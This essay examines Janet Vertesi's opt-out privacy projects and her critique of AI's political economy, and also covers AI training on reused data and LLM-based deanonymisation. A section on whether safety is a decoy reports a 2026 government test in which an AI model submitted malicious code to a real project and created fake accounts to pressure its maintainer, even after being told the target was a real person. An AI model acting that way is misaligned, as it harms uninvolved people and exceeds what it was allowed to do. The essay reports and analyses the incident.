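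Visitors can avoid some of this by paying for lunch in cash, skipping the scavenger hunt and leaving their phones switched off. The ticket is harder to avoid because they need one to get in, and they can't avoid the cameras without covering their faces all day. Vertesi called the trip "undetectable" in the Opt Out Project (2023), and wrote of the "crazy antics" it took. Given the cameras, the most she could realistically have done was keep Disney from connecting the visitors it recorded with her family. That is worthwhile, but it is less than the "data free" of the essay's title. She also had no good way to check, because a family has to identify itself to ask Disney what it knows about them.

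Opting out mostly meant giving up convenience. *Notes on Visiting Disney World* (Fuller, 2024) quotes Vertesi's admission that the app is "a seductive idea" because it offers food when the family wants it and rides without waiting. She was writing about parents worn out by the pandemic. The word "microconvenience" understates what an adult with small children gives up, though an adult alone might not mind a longer queue.

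The trip to Disneyland is more useful as a warning about places people can't avoid than as evidence that they have no choice, since nobody has to go. *Technofuturism in Play*, an academic study of the Disney parks, treats them as a laboratory for public technology and is concerned with what happens as such systems spread into the outside world. It also notes that visitors can often book rides and buy meals without speaking to an employee. Families couldn't simply avoid a hospital or railway station that worked the same way.

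### Why Vertesi started a group

Vertesi had already made "Don't work alone" one of her main lessons in *Reddit, Twitter, and more*, a July 2023 newsletter from the Opt Out Project. People were leaving Twitter one by one, while whole communities on the discussion site Reddit were talking about moving together. Someone who leaves a ten-person group chat alone loses touch with the other nine people there, but the whole group can stay in touch if all ten move together.

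Moving to a new platform as a group is difficult because most people belong to several groups. A family may agree to use Signal, but the children's football team and the office won't necessarily follow, so each member ends up with more apps than before. Moving together makes leaving less painful, but it didn't bring down Reddit. Vertesi wrote of Reddit's "collapse", but the company floated on the stock market the following March.

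Two years later, Vertesi applied this lesson by launching Tech Reclaimers in the Opt Out Project's *Stop the Scroll! And other Opt Out News* (2025). The non-profit offers tips, workshops and help from other members. Its first campaign asked people to stay off their favourite social app for one day a month, starting on 4 July. Vertesi and the software engineer Andy Hull presented the group at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in the talk *ReclaimTech*. In 2026 she spoke about her experiments at the University of California, Berkeley, and announced workshops in Atlanta and New York, with the New York workshop held during a week of events called the Summer of Ludd.

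The group doesn't insist on total refusal. Members could follow the 2026 cleanse on Instagram as well as Signal and Mastodon, and Vertesi asked people who were still on Facebook or X to advertise the day off there. Using Instagram, Facebook and X makes sense because the people the group wants to persuade to leave them are still there.

### Who can afford to opt out

Vertesi agrees with critics that opting out is a privilege. She told Zuckerman that "not everybody can live like this", and described a life of "perpetual tinkering" in which a home server loses its connection to the television or a Raspberry Pi fails while doing something important. She also buys parts for projects that may never work.

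The objection is more serious when the people who most need privacy have little time to spare. In *Privacy Without Power*, the communication scholar Alice Marwick argues that privacy violations follow existing patterns of domination, and that groups labelled dangerous by others, such as Muslims after 9/11, face far more surveillance than most. Someone the police are already watching has more at stake than a professor avoiding nappy advertisements, and may also run a greater risk by behaving in the unusual ways that opting out requires.

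Tech Reclaimers is a partial answer, because members can draw on one another's skills, and at least some of them need to. KenW wrote in *Tech Reclaimers (deGoogle)*, on a forum for the home server software FreedomBox, that many in the group are "non-techies" and that they had asked for an introduction to the software. This is one outsider's impression, but it suggests that the group isn't limited to people who solder phones.

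It is harder to give people the time to opt out than to share skills with them. Vertesi says that people can do one day of the cleanse each month, which makes it manageable but stretches 21 days of instructions over almost two years. No amount of help can free an employee whose firm runs on Google's software from using it. The privilege objection therefore limits what Vertesi can ask of people, but it doesn't give those who can opt out a reason to stay unless their leaving makes things worse for everyone else, and there is little sign that it does.

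### Whether leaving changes anything

Another objection is that a company with a billion users won't notice a few thousand departures. Joël Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, complains that Data Privacy Day brings the usual advice about passwords and permissions when the real problem is "institutional power". *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, by Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum, instead recommends obfuscation, or feeding companies misleading data. This lets a person keep using a service while making the record of that use less reliable.

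There seem to be no public figures on how many people have finished the cleanse, how many stayed away from the services they left, or how much less companies now know about them. This is partly a result of Vertesi's principles, since a site without analytics can't count its readers. But Tech Reclaimers could ask volunteers which services they left and check a year later whether they have stayed away. In Consumer Reports' *Data Defense*, researchers set out to test how well seven paid services remove people from people-search sites, and the cleanse could have a similar trial. The Rebel Tech Alliance claims that being 80% out is enough to "starve" the system of data. That may well be a large improvement for one person, but whether it would starve the system depends on how many people do it, and the Alliance doesn't say how many it would take.

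Vertesi's best reply to critics doesn't depend on large numbers of people opting out. She told Zuckerman that she thinks of her spending as an investment in alternatives, which helps to "hold space open" for them. Jolla can survive without outselling Apple if it has enough customers to pay its engineers, so a few thousand buyers could matter a good deal. If they all gave up because Apple hadn't noticed them, the next person who wanted to leave would have no alternative to switch to.

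*Retro Gaming* (2026), an essay on old video games that Vertesi announced in October as "my piece", applies this idea to leisure. Its subtitle calls retro gaming resistance rather than nostalgia, and it argues that critics of today's technology "have to show them a better way". An old cartridge still works without an account or a company's permission. By contrast, Dayen (2026) reports in *Gamers Organizing to Own What They Buy* that Grand Theft Auto 6 came out on 19 November only as a download, which its publisher could take offline at any time. The old machines show that games don't have to work like this, but they don't help someone who wants to play the new one. The players in Dayen's article have formed a coalition to demand better terms.

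Alternatives can also depend on the companies they are meant to replace, and then loyal users may not be enough to keep them going. Vertesi warned in April 2026 that Google wanted to shut down independent Android app stores such as F-Droid, where people get the Fossify apps she recommends.

She also replies that refusing a system reveals how it works. She learned about the large providers' spam filters by running a mail server that they blocked. Such knowledge can help even people who never opt out, if somebody passes it on. EPIC's reviewers could write their study of opt-out forms only by trying the forms, and the study was among the papers for a privacy bill before the Vermont legislature in May 2026. Refusal could plausibly lead to reform in this way, although a systematic comparison of companies is more useful to a legislator than one household's story.

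### Whether the law would do it better

In *The private is political*, Marwick (2023) argues that individual action cannot fix online privacy, which she considers a matter of social justice. Other people hold and share information about each of us, as Vertesi's uncle did about her, so nobody can protect it alone. Marwick calls this "networked privacy."

The case for law is even clearer in one of Vertesi's own news items. In July 2025 she told readers that major US airlines had sold passengers' data to the Department of Homeland Security through a data broker the airlines owned. Air passengers have no alternative to switch to, as phone users do with Sailfish. They have to give their names, and those who object can only avoid flying or hope that the broker honours an opt-out request. A law against the sale would protect every passenger, including those who had never heard of the sale.

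Vertesi sees refusal as compatible with legal action. In March 2026 she celebrated a jury's finding that Meta and Google were responsible for the harm their addictive platforms did to mental health, and hoped that more would follow. But people who need privacy this year can't wait for stronger laws. Experts convened by Carnegie Mellon's Block Center to discuss privacy regulation for 2026 agreed that the current approach is failing.

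Vertesi's worry about changing governments gives another reason not to rely on law alone. A legislature that protects period-tracker data can later repeal the protection, and prosecutors may then demand whatever the company has kept. They can't demand data that was never collected. A law can also prevent the record from being made, by forbidding companies to collect the data, and it can do so for far more people than a cleanse will reach. A law that only restricts how companies use the data leaves the record in place for the next government.

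## What the case against data collection implies for AI

Vertesi's objection to data turning up in a new setting applies directly to AI, because companies train it on things that people wrote, filmed or said for other reasons. She made this connection in the Opt Out Project's newsletter of 27 March 2026, writing that the game Pokémon Go had really been about "training automated delivery robots" and that this violated players' sense of contextual integrity. Her longer pieces on AI are about labour, knowledge and corporate power, so most of what her privacy argument implies for AI has to be inferred.

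### Pokémon Go and the delivery robots

Pokémon Go players walk around looking for creatures that appear on their phone screens. They can also film public landmarks, such as statues, usually for a reward in the game. Niantic, the company behind the game, used these scans to build a system that matches live pictures from a robot's camera to a 3D model of the streets and sends back the robot's position and heading. Satellite navigation is accurate to about 4.9 metres in the open and less accurate among tall buildings. City pavements are often only about 1.2 metres wide, so a robot that relies on satellites usually can't tell whether it is on the pavement or in the road.

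Niantic Spatial (2026), the mapping business that split from the games business, announced on 10 March that it would supply the system to Coco Robotics, a delivery company. The announcement didn't mention the game or its players. Gioino (2026) reported their role in *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that's now training robots*, and also reported that Coco has about 1,000 robots.

Vertesi's account is broadly right but overstated. She wrote that players' interactions with the game had taught the machines. Niantic had already disputed this after 404 Media's *Pokémon Go Players Have Unwittingly Trained AI to Navigate the World* and similar reports in late 2024. According to mxdwn Games, the company said that only optional scans train its AI, and that merely walking around and playing does not. The system's main job is to tell a robot where it is, whereas Vertesi suggested it was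 to spot obstacles. There is also little sign that anyone had pizza deliveries in mind when the game came out ten years ago. If they had, the purpose of the data would never have changed, and the complaint would be about deception instead of reuse.

Science News Explores' *Pokémon Go players helped build new maps of cities* reports that Niantic told players it would use their scans to develop new technology. But Kathleen Tuite, a software developer who scanned landmarks in the game, recalls that players never learned what their scans might be for. Both accounts can be true because "new technology" could mean almost anything. Tuite had made an earlier game, Photo City, in which players photographed buildings and then saw them appear on a virtual map, so they knew what they were helping to build. By that standard, Niantic's notice was too vague for informed consent. The harm to privacy seems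 small, though, because a film of a statue reveals little about the person holding the phone except where they were.

A player who refused to scan their own street would not have kept it off the map, because the newest version of the system also works near landmarks that nobody has scanned. Niantic Spatial used the detailed scans to train an AI to work elsewhere with rougher data, which its technology chief, Brian McClendon, calls "a quick cheat sheet." He won't say where that data comes from.

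### Refusing to train a model

Someone who closes an account with an advertising company can at least hope that it deletes their file. A trained AI model has no separate file on each contributor to delete, because training uses a huge number of examples to adjust the model's internal numbers slightly, batch by batch. Vertesi's usual advice, to retrieve old data and close the account, therefore helps only if people follow it before training.

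This makes the default setting very important. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both trained on consumers' chats unless the user switched this off. A person who finds the setting after a year can protect future conversations, but probably not the ones that have already been used to train a model. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away, but a crawler can ignore it, and the file doesn't cover copies of their text on other people's sites.

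Keeping one's writing out of AI training, even when it fully succeeds, achieves less than keeping data from advertisers. Withholding data from a marketer limits what the marketer knows about a person, but leaving one person's writing out of a model's training barely reduces the model's abilities, including its ability to draw conclusions about that person.

Lermen and colleagues, whose agent unmasked users of Hacker News, also measured this ability under more controlled conditions. They took pairs of online profiles that they already knew belonged to the same people and had language models pull identifying details out of the text, search for likely matches and reason about the best candidates. At best, the method found 68% of the true matches while 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy. Suppose that 1,000 people each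 have a second profile to find. The method would correctly match 680 of them, and it would propose

$$\frac{680}{0.9} \approx 756$$

matches in all, of which about 76 would be wrong. An advertiser could live with that error rate, but it would be alarming if the police used it.

Vertesi's pregnancy precautions would work fairly well against this kind of attack, because an Amazon account under a false name contains hardly any prose. A pseudonymous forum account is much more exposed, because its owner can give themselves away by mentioning a job, a city and a dog, even if they use Tor and change their name and email address. The only sure defence is to write less, which is a lot to give up for privacy.

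### When other people wear the recorder

Vertesi's uncle disclosed her pregnancy by typing a message, but new devices can reveal information about bystanders without anybody deciding to disclose it. In *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)*, Klosowski (2026) writes for EFF that Meta's and Google's smart glasses can record whatever the wearer looks at or use AI to describe it. An Apple Watch can now transcribe or summarise its owner's day, and Amazon's Bee devices can record and transcribe everything.

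A Meta spokesperson told Gizmodo that humans review AI content to improve the product, "for which we get clear user consent". That consent comes from the person wearing the smart glasses. Other people in the picture have no account and no settings to change. EFF points out that they can only notice the camera and ask the wearer to stop. A bill in Pennsylvania would require a visible sign that a device is recording. The Atlantic Council's *Smart glasses are the blind spot in US privacy law* argues that bystanders would still have to catch offenders, and that hundreds of online tutorials explain how to remove the recording light.

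Individual opting out fails almost completely in this case, but collective refusal does better because banning the glasses from a venue protects everyone inside, including people who have never thought about the issue. Some schools, courts and restaurants have banned them, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026). DEF CON, the hacker conference where Vertesi and Hull presented Tech Reclaimers, has reportedly banned them too.

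### What Vertesi wrote about AI in 2024

Vertesi's earlier criticism of AI had little to do with personal data. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Vertesi (2024) responded to the news that Amazon was scaling back its "Just Walk Out" shops, where customers left with their shopping and a supposedly automatic system billed them. Workers in India had been reviewing the camera footage, though Amazon said that they mainly labelled it to improve the system and checked only a small minority of purchases. Vertesi concluded that AI is "just today's buzzword for 'outsourcing'". She also described a start-up that was so busy recruiting engineers and pleasing investors that it handed its whole "AI" product to workers in the Philippines, who did the tasks one at a time.

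She also described what she and colleagues at Princeton call pre-automation. A company promises an automated service, hires people to do the work in the meantime, and uses the investment this attracts to build a monopoly, even though the automation may never arrive.

The essay is now badly out of date as a description of AI in general. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Low-paid remote workers were not secretly doing the work in either case. The laws Vertesi proposes to protect skilled workers at home from offshoring would also do little for workers replaced by software.

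Her point about hidden labour has aged better, especially for robots. *Behind the Curtain* (Miller, 2026) describes engineers who spent months trying to get a humanoid robot to take the cap off a bottle. The robot eventually did so with a jittery movement that became one second of a demonstration video. The story supports the claim that demonstrations hide work, but not the claim about outsourcing, because these engineers were not underpaid contractors abroad. Vertesi's remark that the future of work is "an arrangement" of people and money also holds however capable machines become. If software can do a job, somebody still decides whether to dismiss the person who did it and who keeps the savings.

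Two months later, in the Opt Out Project's *The Encyclopedia Project and more* (2024), Vertesi explained that she had bought an encyclopedia after Google's search engine returned advice to eat rocks. In a related essay, *The Encyclopedia Project, or How to Know in the Age of AI*, she warned that people who can't weigh competing truths will end up with "a loudest voice that wins". She argued that optimising a model doesn't produce knowledge, and that knowledge loses when it has to compete with text produced without regard for the truth.

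Models have improved since then, but invented facts still get through. Fortune (2026) reported on an audit in The Lancet by the Columbia researcher Topaz and colleagues, who checked 97 million citations in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. They found that nearly 3,000 of the papers cited works that don't exist, with more than 4,000 such references in total. That is about one paper in 800 and one citation in 24,000. AI didn't invent all of them, though Topaz said the rise went "vertical" in 2024. The audit supports Vertesi's worry but complicates her solution. A printed encyclopedia is trustworthy because editors checked it, but these references appeared in published papers.

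Vertesi doesn't think AI had to turn out this way. In the Opt Out Project's *AI is just "outsourcing," ethical Mars rovers, fireside chats, and more* (2024), she recommended an article she had written on how NASA's Mars rovers could inspire more ethical AI, and said she is "not anti-technology at all". Her interview with Reimagining the Internet takes its title from the point that the rover isn't stealing our data. A rover collects data all day, but the data is about rocks, and the rover serves the scientists who sent it. It shows that a sophisticated robot doesn't have to be funded by advertising. The example is less useful for chatbots because, unlike them, a rover doesn't need to learn from the writing of millions of strangers.

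### The Project of AI and its decoys

The 2024 essay on outsourcing called AI "a powerful decoy". The word "decoy" is central to a larger argument in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (2026). Vertesi wrote the paper with danah boyd and Benjamin Shestakofsky of Cornell and Alex Taylor of Edinburgh, and presented it in June at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The paper uses "the Project of AI" to mean the network of money, companies and infrastructure that builds AI.

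They borrow the idea of network power from the sociologist Manuel Castells, who studied Rupert Murdoch's media empire. On this view, the most powerful people in an information society are those who decide how its networks connect. AI companies and their investors fund one another, trade access to chips and data centres, and both compete and cooperate, as Microsoft and OpenAI do. A newcomer that takes customers from one of them may still rent its computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and so add to their profits. Removing a single company or chief executive would leave the network largely intact.

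A decoy is a debate that seems to hold AI companies to account but draws attention away from this network. Companies create some decoys on purpose, and well-meaning critics create others. The paper describes five:

| Decoy | What people debate | What they overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | What AI really is and what it can do | The vagueness is useful, because companies can attach the word to whatever needs funding |
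| Inevitability | When more advanced AI will arrive | People are choosing to build it, and the prediction helps them raise money |
| Disruption | How many jobs AI will take | Companies use AI as an excuse for ordinary layoffs and for moving work abroad |
| Safety | How to make models reliable and prevent a catastrophe | Companies present themselves as the best people to manage a danger they are creating |
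| Regulatory | What rules AI companies should follow | Established companies can shape the rules to suit themselves and keep rivals out |

The authors' example of the regulatory decoy is OpenAI chief Sam Altman's request to the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license a limited number of AI developers. They also criticise the EU's AI Act, which often leaves companies to assess the risks of their own systems.

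The authors recommend that researchers study the physical sites where the network takes shape, the finance behind it, and the movement of data, people and capital between countries. They distrust any single discipline that claims to have the solution. In practical terms, they suggest higher taxes on capital gains, stricter antitrust enforcement and an end to tax loopholes for investors. boyd (2026) writes more bluntly in *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)* that "we won't create accountability by futzing with the technical affordances".

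The argument is persuasive about who gains from some of these debates, but it doesn't establish that the debates cause the neglect. That would require evidence that people who study biased algorithms would otherwise work on antitrust, or that legislators can attend to only one of these issues. The paper also claims that even critics add momentum to the Project, which makes it hard to imagine a criticism of AI products that would count against the theory. It attributes the upheaval around AI to powerful investors seizing an uncertain moment, not to a technology with unprecedented results. Given what AI did in the second half of 2026, both explanations now seem necessary.

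### Whether safety is a decoy

A worry can be convenient for a company and still be correct. In a July 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately.

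Higher taxes on Anthropic's investors wouldn't have changed what the model did. Whoever owned the model, even a university or a workers' cooperative, somebody would have had to do the technical work of finding out why it did things it could recognise as harmful.

Still, people made the decisions that let the model reach a real project. The institute ran the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The incident partly supports the claim by Vertesi and colleagues that safety always comes down to organisations and their resources. Their objection is strongest against companies that cite safety research to avoid questions about who controls them, and much weaker against the research itself.

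### Products and networks

Vertesi and colleagues want critics to take aim at the whole enterprise "instead of at individual players or product specifications", but they don't discuss opting out. Vertesi's cyber-cleanse deals with individual players and products, one day at a time, so it is an open question whether these two parts of her work are compatible.

The paper could support a harsh view of opting out of AI. A setting that keeps a user's chats out of training looks a lot like a decoy. The company gets credit for offering a choice, most users probably never change the setting, and the investors and data centres are unaffected. Some alternatives also depend on the same network. For example, Vertesi's website is hosted on GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, OpenAI's partner.

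But according to the paper, the Project's power also depends on the public and institutions continuing to take part, so refusal has some role. Opting out can also protect a particular person, a purpose barely discussed in the paper. Vertesi didn't need to weaken Google to keep nappy advertisements off her screen. The two approaches conflict only if someone offers personal settings as a way of holding the industry to account.

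The EU's Digital Markets Act is relevant to both data collection and AI. It lets EU users unlink some of Google's services, and the authors prefer it to the EU's AI Act because it regulates how dominant companies operate and not just what they make. The authors also ask how collecting personal data feeds the Project of AI, but leave the answer to future research.

Some of that research may come from Princeton SocietalAI. In the Opt Out Project's newsletter of 2 November 2026, Vertesi wrote that she was about to launch it as an initiative to study AI "on the ground in our knowledge institutions". Opperman had described the group as new in March, so it already existed in some form. The plan is in some tension with the paper, which compares closely studying how people work with an AI tool to cataloguing deck chairs on the Titanic. But universities buy AI products and set the rules for using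 them, so they are a good place to see how a company's power reaches an individual.

Students in Vertesi's design course asked their peers what pushed them to use AI, and heard about heavy workloads, compulsory courses in unfamiliar subjects and worries about careers. Vertesi thinks such conditions can make the choice to use AI less voluntary than it appears, much as she had argued about Google. Institutions can remove some of that pressure. In a comment on Opperman's article, the Princeton historian Molly Greene reported that she had complained to the university library about an AI tool that offered to summarise scholarly articles for students, and the library turned it off.
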